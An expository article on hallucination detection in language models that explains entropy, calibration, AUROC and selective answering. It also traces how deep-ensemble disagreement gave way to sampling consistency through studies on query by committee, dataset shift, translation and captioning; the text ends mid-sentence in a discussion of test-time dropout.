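# From ensemble disagreement to sampling consistency for detecting language model hallucination

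## Hallucination, uncertainty and how a detector is judged

A hallucination is a fluent language model output that is false or unsupported by the source it was meant to rely on. Hallucination detection is the attempt to flag such outputs automatically, often without a reference text to check them against. Many methods borrow from an older machine learning practice, in which engineers train several models separately for the same task and use them together as an ensemble (a deep ensemble, if the models are neural networks). When the models' predictions on an input differ, this ensemble disagreement indicates that the answer may be wrong. Training a large language model several times is very expensive, so most hallucination checks draw several answers to the same question from one model and treat sample agreement, or how closely the answers match in meaning, as a sign of truth.

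Hallucination has persisted through several generations of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists producing text free of false statements "with very high reliability" among the things that most experts agree current systems cannot do.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it. Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

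A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the program squares them and rescales them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At T = 0 it always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

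Studies of hallucination use different sampling settings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1, and one more at 0.1 to represent the model's best answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared the greedy answer with fifteen samples at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues report that their detector was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but a count of unanimous answers is bound to be. If a one-token answer has probability 0.7 at T = 1, fifteen draws at that temperature will all return it about once in 200 attempts. At T = 0.5, with the other two tokens as above, they will all return it nearly one time in four. A figure for how often a model repeats itself is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

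The probabilities come from training. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues a text in a way that resembles its training data. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using examples, human preferences or rewards. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer.

Post-training can also change how reliable a model's probabilities are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were right. Calibration was poorer after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

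### Types of hallucination

Papers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, while Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use it for any nonfactual content. Tan and colleagues consider the word ambiguous and refer to error detection instead. For a detector that asks the model the same question repeatedly, the definition matters less than whether a wrong answer recurs or changes.

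Language models sometimes give a different wrong answer each time they are asked the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and define them by their sensitivity to irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the random sampling. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

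Other wrong answers recur across samples. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model may repeat it on every draw. Tan and colleagues call this kind of repeated error a "self-consistent error". By their definition, the greedy answer must be wrong and all fifteen samples must mean the same as it, where two answers mean the same if each entails the other. If even one sample differs in meaning, they class the error as inconsistent. They leave the causes open but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. Farquhar and colleagues add systematic failures of reasoning, and state that their method does not address any of these.

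A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. For example, it may summarize a contract with a 30-day notice period as requiring 60 days' notice. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call this a faithfulness hallucination, and call a conflict with the real world a factuality hallucination. They attribute one form of faithfulness hallucination to models answering from what they learned in training instead of from the text in the prompt. The two types differ in what the answer is checked against, so an unfaithful answer may vary or stay the same across repeated samples. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" varied between 2 and 3 over ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one.

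### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, since the outcome is certain.

The same sum applies to a model's answers if the share of samples that give each answer replaces its probability. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and ten different answers give about 3.3 bits. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use, groups answers by meaning before computing the sum, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" do not count as a disagreement. Entropy does not measure whether answers are true, so ten samples of the same misconception also have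 an entropy of 0.

A model's answers to the same question can vary because of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfect model. Asked to "Name a city in France", such a model might return Lyon on one draw and Lille on the next, here because the question has several right answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Uncertainty about Adam Kalai's birthday is epistemic, because there is one right answer and a model whose training text stated it often enough would return it.

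Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors in this second case. When facts are arbitrary and follow no pattern that a model could learn, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears in the data many times.

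A model asked ten times to name a French city, and ten times for an obscure person's birthday, could give ten different answers to each question, with the same entropy. The spread is a warning sign only for the birthday, because the city question has many correct answers. Kang and colleagues point out that evaluations based on whether answers are correct effectively test epistemic uncertainty, so a detector that reacts to harmless variety scores worse on them.

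### How researchers score a detector

A detector assigns each answer an uncertainty score. Turning scores into decisions requires choosing a threshold and flagging every answer on the uncertain side of it, as Bouchard and Chauhan do. To test the detector, researchers take questions with reference answers and label each of the model's answers right or wrong. Comparing strings of text takes little compute, but it penalizes correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Many studies use a language model as the grader instead. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), for example, used Llama 3 70B. A model judge handles paraphrase better, but it may be biased, as Kang and colleagues warn. Any mistakes in the labels affect every result calculated from them.

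The usual summary figure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Consider six answers, the last of them a repeated error, on which every sample agreed:

| Uncertainty score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
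|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Without the repeated error, two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers, and the wrong answer at 0.6 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The repeated error brings the total to nine pairs and scores lower than all three right answers, so the AUROC drops to 5/9, or 0.56, which is hardly better than guessing.

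An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. Tan and colleagues found this for repeated errors when they tested semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with science questions. The AUROC was 0.46 for those errors, compared with 0.88 for inconsistent errors.

Results from Kang and colleagues give a sense of what values are ordinary. They ran sixteen detection methods on trivia questions with Llama 3 8B, a similarly small model, and obtained values from 0.52 to 0.86. On biographies, where one output contains many separate claims, no method reached 0.70.

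AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't reflect how many answers are wrong to begin with or how much the detector would help a user. Selective answering comes closer to measuring that benefit. The system withholds the answers with the highest uncertainty scores, and researchers measure the error rate among the rest. In the table, three of the six answers are wrong. Withholding the most uncertain answer leaves two errors in five, or 40%. Withholding a second removes a right answer and raises the rate to 50%, and withholding a third lowers it to 33%. The repeated error has the lowest score, so it remains until the system withholds every answer.

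Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. Hamidieh and colleagues report accuracy at 90% and 80% coverage, along with the whole curve of error rate against coverage. Farquhar and colleagues use the area under the corresponding accuracy curve, and they note that it is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's initial accuracy, which makes models harder to compare. Kang and colleagues correct for this with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is the area under the detector's curve minus the area that random withholding would give, divided by the same difference for an ideal detector that withholds every wrong answer first. The ratio is 0 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for the ideal one. No single number is enough to choose a detector, because two curves can cross, and the better choice then depends on how many answers the user is willing to lose.

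### The question in dispute

Farquhar and colleagues argue that variation among one model's answers detects an important class of hallucinations, those caused by a lack of knowledge. Hamidieh and colleagues disagree, arguing that this variation captures only aleatoric uncertainty and that judging whether to trust a model on a given question requires comparing it with other models.

Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Hamidieh and colleagues call any unpredictability in a given model's responses aleatoric, while Kang and colleagues reserve the term for variability in the data that no model could remove. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for one birthday would be aleatoric under the first definition. Kalai and colleagues treat the same case as epistemic, because the necessary knowledge was missing from the training data.

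Agreed terms for classifying variation between answers would not help with an error that a model repeats every time, because its answers don't vary. A second, separately trained model might give a different answer and expose the error, or it might have learned the same misconception from similar text. The practical question is whether several answers from one model can substitute for answers from several models.

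## The case for several trained models

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data usually end with different settings. Advocates of ensembles reason that the resulting networks should agree where the training examples settle the answer and differ where the examples leave it open, because there nothing has pushed them toward the same answer. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes an ensemble as an average over "multiple models consistent with the training data".

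### Committees of networks

Early work on ensembles aimed to reduce errors. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, studied networks that classify inputs. They tuned the networks by cross-validation (testing on examples held out of training), then reduced the remaining error with ensembles of similar networks.

A majority vote among several networks can be more accurate than a single network, but the benefit depends on how much their mistakes differ. Suppose that five networks each misclassify 20% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same input, which happens about 6% of the time. If all five make their mistakes on the same inputs, the vote is wrong 20% of the time and the extra networks add nothing.

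Two years later, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's *Query by Committee* used disagreement for another purpose, to choose which example to label next. Labels are often expensive, so a learner that can choose its examples should choose informative ones. In this method, several "students" train on the same labeled examples. The algorithm then looks for an input that half of the students classify as positive and half as negative, obtains its true label, adds it to the training set and retrains the students.

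Their simplest example is a guessing game. The learner proposes numbers to find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and learns whether each proposal is too high or too low. Suppose it already knows that 0.3 is too low and 0.5 is too high. Every guess between 0.3 and 0.5 fits these facts, and each student picks one such guess at random. All students then agree, correctly, that 0.2 is too low and 0.9 is too high. They can disagree only about proposals between 0.3 and 0.5, where the data don't determine the answer.

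Seung and colleagues call the set of rules that fit the data so far the version space. A proposal of 0.4 cuts it in half whatever the answer, and so yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. Ten such questions shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Ten random proposals leave about a sixth of it on average, because most of them fall where the answer is already known. Measuring the version space is impractical for most models, but a committee can approximate the halving strategy without doing so. As the committee grows, an even split among its members comes closer to an even split of the version space.

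The same pattern appeared when the students were perceptrons, simple one-layer networks, learning to imitate another perceptron. With few examples, questions chosen by a committee of two did hardly better than random ones. As examples accumulated, the committee's error fell exponentially, while the error from random questions fell only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) later proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that error falls exponentially whenever the information gained by a two-member committee stays above some positive minimum.

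These results depend on the strong assumption that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the true rule exactly. The true rule is then always in the version space, so any answer that every rule there gives must be right. This guarantee fails if the labels contain errors or the students cannot represent the true rule. It also doesn't cover a small committee, which may agree by chance. In the guessing game, two students that picked 0.41 and 0.43 would both call 0.35 too low, and both would be wrong if the hidden number were 0.32.

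### What disagreement says about error

For tasks in which the output is a number, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how disagreement relates to error. Let f be the true value for some input, vᵢ the prediction of member i, and v̄ the average of the M predictions, which serves as the ensemble's output. Then

(f − v̄)² = (1/M) Σ (f − vᵢ)² − (1/M) Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²

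The squared error of the ensemble's average prediction equals the mean squared error of its members minus the mean squared difference between their predictions and that average. Krogh and Vedelsby call this last term the ambiguity. The identity also holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Write a member's error, f − vᵢ, as (f − v̄) + (v̄ − vᵢ). Its square is

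(f − v̄)² + (v̄ − vᵢ)² + 2(f − v̄)(v̄ − vᵢ)

Averaging over the members removes the last term, because the differences between the members and their average sum to zero. So the mean member error is the ensemble's error plus the spread, and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the identity.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. The average prediction is 11, and the members' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the direct calculation, (11 − 10)² = 1.

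For error detection, the useful property of the spread is that it does not involve f. Anyone can compute it on an input whose true value is unknown. And because a squared error cannot be negative, the mean error of the members is at least as large as the spread. If the members are far apart, at least some of them must be badly wrong. (Their average may still be right: predictions of 8 and 12 average to exactly 10.)

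Agreement among the members does not guarantee low error, as Krogh and Vedelsby themselves note. Three members that all predict 13 have a spread of 0 but a squared error of 9. Krogh and Vedelsby expect low spread with high error when the ensemble is strongly biased, because its members then compute nearly the same function and agree even on inputs far from the training data. A misconception that every member has learned would have the same effect.

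How closely the spread follows the error in between has to be measured. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and found a strong but imperfect correlation between spread and error. In another experiment they used the spread to choose the training data, extending query by committee to numerical outputs. Starting from one example, they repeatedly generated 800 random inputs and added the one on which the five networks differed most. The resulting networks were more accurate than networks trained on randomly chosen inputs, and the results varied less from run to run.

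The identity also shows that more spread lowers the ensemble's error unless the members' average error rises by at least as much. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, solved a simple model of linear learners exactly and found that large ensembles do better with members that overfit, meaning that they fit accidental features of their training data. Overfitting would harm a learner used alone, but averaging across a large ensemble removes much of the damage.

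### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, applied the idea to modern deep networks and made uncertainty its main purpose. The leading alternative was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights instead of one setting. Such networks were harder to implement and slower to train. The deep ensemble needs only ordinary training, repeated several times:

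1. Choose the number of networks, M. The default is 5.
2. Have each network output a probability for every possible answer, and train it with a proper scoring rule. This is a measure of forecast quality that a network can maximize, on average, only by giving the true probabilities. The usual training objective for classifiers, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is one.
3. Start each network from different random weights.
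4. Train every network on the whole dataset, shuffled differently each time. The networks do not interact, so the runs can take place in parallel.
5. Optionally, add adversarial examples, which are training inputs altered slightly in a direction that increases the network's error. This makes the predictions change more smoothly from one input to the next.
6. For a new input, average the M sets of probabilities.

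Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the data so that the members would differ. The usual sampling method gives each member only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety on their own.

The spread between networks is only part of their uncertainty. A common shortcut was to train several networks to output a single number each and use the spread of those numbers as the error estimate. On a small curve-fitting problem with 20 noisy points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed that this worked less well than training each network to estimate the noise too. An ensemble of such networks did better still, especially far from the training points.

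To test the method on unfamiliar inputs, networks trained on images of handwritten digits were shown images of letters. The networks could answer only with a digit, so every answer to a letter was wrong, and a good uncertainty estimate would spread probability widely over the ten digits. The test compared the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one trained network by switching off random parts of it. Such copies tend to vary less than separately trained networks. Both methods gave low entropy on digits, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster as the number of networks grew, while dropout remained highly confident about some letters.

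The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. They had all learned from the same digits to associate that shape with 1, so they made the same mistake. They disagreed more on letters that looked less like any digit.

Two further tests gave similar results. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers became more uncertain when shown objects and animals, and networks trained only on pictures of dogs became more uncertain about other images as the ensemble grew. Larger ensembles were also more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

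### When the data move away from training

Letters shown to a digit classifier are an extreme case. Data more often drift gradually, as when a camera lens gets dirty or customers' habits change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared uncertainty methods under this kind of change, known as dataset shift. Lakshminarayanan co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent check of deep ensembles, though the group released its code and predictions.

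They compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, several approximate Bayesian methods and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence with one number, chosen so that the probabilities are well calibrated on held-out data. The tasks covered images, newsgroup posts, clicks on advertisements and bacterial DNA. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

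Among other things, they measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy. A value of 0.1 means the two differ by ten percentage points on average. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error across the distorted versions of each dataset. The upper quartile shows how the methods did on the more damaging distortions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
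|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted images but not on heavily distorted ones. The ensemble degraded the least and was the most accurate method on distorted images. Five networks provided most of the benefit, and increasing the ensemble to 50 helped a little more.

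The results for text were similar. Ovadia and colleagues trained small networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave them posts from ten other topics. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics.

Ensembles did not perform best in every test. On rotated or sideways-shifted handwritten digits, one of the Bayesian methods did best, although it was hard to train on larger problems. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical values had been replaced at random. On bacterial DNA, the ensemble did best but was still badly overconfident. The test mixed known and unknown classes of bacteria, and fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

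An ensemble of ten networks also requires ten times the computation and storage of a single network. Dropout with ten passes requires about as much computation as the ensemble but stores only one network.

### Splitting the entropy

In most of these tests, researchers scored the ensemble's averaged prediction. This average can be uncertain because each member is uncertain or because confident members disagree. Researchers can use entropy to measure the two contributions separately.

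Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that member i gives to answer y, and let p̄(y) be the average over M members. The total entropy is the entropy of this average, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y). Since p̄ is an average, the total entropy is also the mean over members of

−Σ pᵢ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

For each answer, −log₂ p̄(y) equals −log₂ pᵢ(y) + log₂ [pᵢ(y)/p̄(y)]. Substituting this splits each member's term in two. One part is H(pᵢ), the member's own entropy. The other is

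KL(pᵢ‖p̄) = Σ pᵢ(y) log₂ [pᵢ(y)/p̄(y)]

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Taking the mean over members gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

Total entropy is the average entropy of the ensemble's members plus their disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the same disagreement term but sum the divergences instead of averaging them.

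The disagreement term is also known as mutual information. If we pick a member at random and draw an answer from its probabilities, the term is the number of bits by which knowing the member reduces uncertainty about the answer. If all members have the same probabilities, knowing which one we picked doesn't help, so the term is 0.

Consider an ensemble of four members and a question with two possible answers, A and B:

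| Probability of A, by member | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

When every member of the ensemble gives 50/50, the average is also 50/50, and all of its 1 bit of entropy comes from uncertainty within the members. A fair coin toss should produce this result, and training more networks would not change it. When two members put 99% on A and two put 99% on B, the average is still 50/50 and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is only −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between members. If the question has one right answer, two of the four members must be confidently wrong.

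Distinguishing the coin toss from the confident conflict requires the members' separate probabilities, not just their average. In the last row, all four members are confident of A, and both terms are close to zero whether A is true or false.

Researchers usually interpret mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In the special case of query by committee, each student gives a definite answer, so mean member entropy is 0 and disagreement makes up the total. Calculating the split requires a probability for every possible answer, which is easy when the answer is one of ten digits but not when it is a whole sentence, as in the ensembles that researchers later built for translation and image captioning.

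### Whether one larger model would do

If an ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation of one, an engineer could use the same amount to train one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that the larger network can provide the same benefits. They accept that an ensemble is more accurate than its individual members and estimates uncertainty better, but they dispute the usual explanation, that disagreement among members supplies information about unfamiliar inputs that no single network could.

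Their main test uses the same form of split as above, but with 1 − Σ p(y)² in place of entropy and the variance of the members' probabilities as the measure of disagreement. In the four-member conflict, disagreement accounts for 0.48 of the total of 0.50. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. They measured disagreement on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, such as photographs from another collection or images with added blur.

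The networks disagreed more on shifted images, as the usual explanation predicts, but each network was also less certain about those images. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images with the same mean member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly equal, with differences that were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant. If disagreement were a separate signal of unfamiliarity, confident members should have contradicted one another more often on the shifted images, but they did not.

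Another experiment compared an ensemble with a larger network. On a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four networks of a standard design and one much wider network had the same Brier score, 0.210. Ensembling and widening also helped with largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones. The Krogh and Vedelsby identity also applies to the Brier score, so an ensemble improves on its members' mean score by exactly the variance of their probabilities. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement predicts how much a larger model would improve the answer.

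They also examined accuracy under shift, using 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted images, and the same relationship held for ensembles, including those that mixed different network designs. On this evidence, an ensemble is more robust than its members only because it is more accurate on ordinary images, as a better single network would be.

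Ovadia and colleagues checked whether their ensemble outperformed single networks merely because of its size. They doubled the number of filters, the pattern-detecting units in an image network. Under medium and strong distortion, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals, so they did not match the ensemble. This result is compatible with the claim by Abe and colleagues, which is only that an ensemble has no advantage over a single network chosen to perform equally well. Doubling the filters evidently did not produce such a network. Together, the two papers show that finding the right single network takes some work. Abe and colleagues acknowledge this and still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network without redesigning it.

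There is also some evidence that the principle behind ensembles is sounder than deep ensembles themselves. Abe and colleagues carried out exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every model by how well it fits the data and is possible only for simple models. They found higher disagreement on shifted data even after allowing for the noise in the observations. The students in query by committee were likewise random draws from all the rules that fit the data, but networks that start from different random weights are not such a sample and may resemble one another more than fitting the data requires. The objection is therefore strongest against reading a deep ensemble's disagreement as a direct measurement of epistemic uncertainty. Abe and colleagues advise caution about that reading, and their evidence justifies this caution for image classifiers. They expect many of their results to depend on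 very large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, and they do not extend the results to ensembles of simpler learners.

For error detection, though, disagreement only has to rank wrong answers above right ones, even if another model could supply the same information. If disagreement shows where a larger model would do better, someone without a larger model can use it to choose which answers to check. Such disagreement is also close to the definition of epistemic uncertainty. A larger network can replace the ensemble only if its own probabilities are trustworthy. The classifiers in these experiments had been trained to give good probabilities, but a language model may not give them after post-training, as GPT-4's poorer calibration showed. Comparing its answers with those of separately trained models could then reveal errors that it makes with high confidence.

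## The step from several models to several outputs

Researchers had to decide what it means for models to disagree about a sentence before they could apply ensembles to translations and image captions. Between about 2020 and 2022, they also changed the source of the variation. Some trained several sets of weights, some switched off random parts of one network, and others drew several outputs from one unchanged model. Over the same period, they shifted from comparing the probabilities that models give to an output toward comparing the text of the outputs.

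### Ensemble scores for whole sentences

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) applied deep ensembles to translation and speech recognition. They trained ten models to translate English into German, ten to translate English into French and six to transcribe speech. Within each group, the models differed only in their weights, which started from different random values. Malinin and Gales mainly compared the models' probabilities.

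They scored uncertainty at two levels. A token-level score measures uncertainty about the next token, given the tokens before it. The possible answers are the tokens in the vocabulary, so entropy splits into mean member entropy and disagreement just as it does for digits. A sequence-level score measures uncertainty about the whole output, and computing it exactly would require the probability of every possible output. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token outputs.

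Malinin and Gales therefore estimated sequence-level scores from the outputs that beam search finds. This procedure extends several partial outputs at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. For an output y of L tokens, their simplest estimate of total uncertainty is

−(1/L) ln P(y)

where P(y) is the probability that the combined ensemble gives to y. If the ensemble gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22)/3, or 0.34. Dividing by L stops long sentences from looking uncertain merely because they are long. An alternative estimate averages the entropy of the next token over all positions, so it also counts words that the ensemble considered but did not produce.

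To measure disagreement, they introduced reverse mutual information. The usual disagreement term averages KL(pᵢ‖p̄), the divergence of each member from the ensemble's average, while the reverse version averages KL(p̄‖pᵢ). The reverse version is large when a member gives very low probability to an output that has high probability under the ensemble's average. If two members give 99% probability to answer A and two give 99% to B, the usual term is 0.92 bits and the reverse one is 2.33 bits. The reverse version also takes less computation to estimate, because it needs outputs only from the combined ensemble, not from each member separately.

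The best score depended on the task. The table shows the best of several variants of each kind of score. It gives the prediction–rejection ratio (1 is ideal) for detecting errors and the AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones.

| Task | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, speech from audiobooks | 0.659 | 0.610 |
| Errors, speech from meetings | 0.668 | 0.635 |
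| Errors, English to German | 0.458 | 0.289 |
| Errors, English to French | 0.390 | 0.324 |
| Unfamiliar input to the English–German models: transcribed speech | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| Same models: English with shuffled words | 0.845 | 0.969 |
| Same models: French | 0.271 | 0.807 |
| Same models: German | 0.408 | 0.892 |

Total uncertainty was better at finding errors in every test. A likely reason is that a noisy recording or an ambiguous sentence can cause an error even when all the members have learned the task equally well. Token-level scores gave the same result for speech. (Malinin and Gales did not test them on translation errors, because a correct translation may order its words differently from the reference.)

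Disagreement was better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar inputs to the translation models, especially inputs in the wrong language. When given French or German, the English–German ensemble tended to copy the text with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower than for ordinary English, which explains the AUROCs below 0.5. The members' probabilities still differed enough for reverse mutual information to identify most of these inputs. For speech recognition, the choice of score made little difference.

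### Hallucination in captions and table descriptions

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, applied the same kind of ensemble to hallucination. They trained image captioning models of four designs, with five models per design, and split the entropy of each token into its two parts. Here too, the weights varied and the method compared probabilities. They counted an object mentioned in a caption as a hallucination if it was not in the image, and also labeled verbs by hand in 400 captions per design.

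Hallucination rose with total entropy. Depending on the design, 0% to 3% of verbs with an entropy below 0.8 didn't fit the image, compared with 22% to 44% of verbs with an entropy above 4.

In all four designs, disagreement between ensemble members (epistemic uncertainty) correlated more strongly with hallucination than the members' mean entropy (aleatoric uncertainty) did. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 for disagreement and from 0.13 to 0.30 for mean entropy. In one design they were nearly equal, at 0.313 and 0.299. Both relations are weak, since even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variance.

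Their other experiment gives a clearer reason to separate the two. They changed beam search so that it maximizes

log P(y) − λu(y)

where u is the uncertainty of the output and λ sets the size of the penalty. In one design, 5.5% of the objects mentioned were hallucinations without a penalty. The largest penalty on disagreement reduced this to 3.6%, and 4.6% of captions became generic. The largest penalty on mean member entropy reduced it to 4.1%, but 28.4% of captions became generic, with text such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Stock phrases have low entropy for any image, so a penalty on entropy favors them.

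For a second task, Xiao and Wang had models write sentences describing Wikipedia tables. Human raters judged 99% of the least uncertain sentences faithful to the table, compared with 41% of the most uncertain. Penalizing disagreement within a five-model ensemble raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but chance could explain that difference because each setting had only 100 sentences. The share of fluent sentences fell from 92% to 83%.

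These results differ from those of Malinin and Gales, who found that total uncertainty was best for detecting errors, but the two papers also count different things as errors. Malinin and Gales scored translations by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, which penalizes a good translation that uses different words. Xiao and Wang counted objects and actions that were not in the image. A caption can use many different words for the same scene, which raises entropy without adding hallucinations.

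### One network with random parts switched off

Monte Carlo dropout, the single-network method compared with deep ensembles earlier, is also known as test-time dropout. Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting by setting a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Each pass then uses a new random mask, the pattern of units set to zero, so the probabilities differ slightly from pass to pass.

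Gal and Ghahramani justified this mathematically by showing that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to an approximation of a known Bayesian model. In this interpretation, each dropout mask is an approximate sample from a distribution over weights.

In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) used test-time dropout to judge translations without a reference. For each of six language pairs, they ran one translation model 30 times per sentence, with a dropout rate of 30%. Some of their scores used the probability of the original translation under each dropout mask. For another score, the model translated the sentence anew under each mask, and they averaged the similarity in wording over all pairs of translations. They measured similarity with Meteor, a standard tool for comparing a translation with a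 reference.

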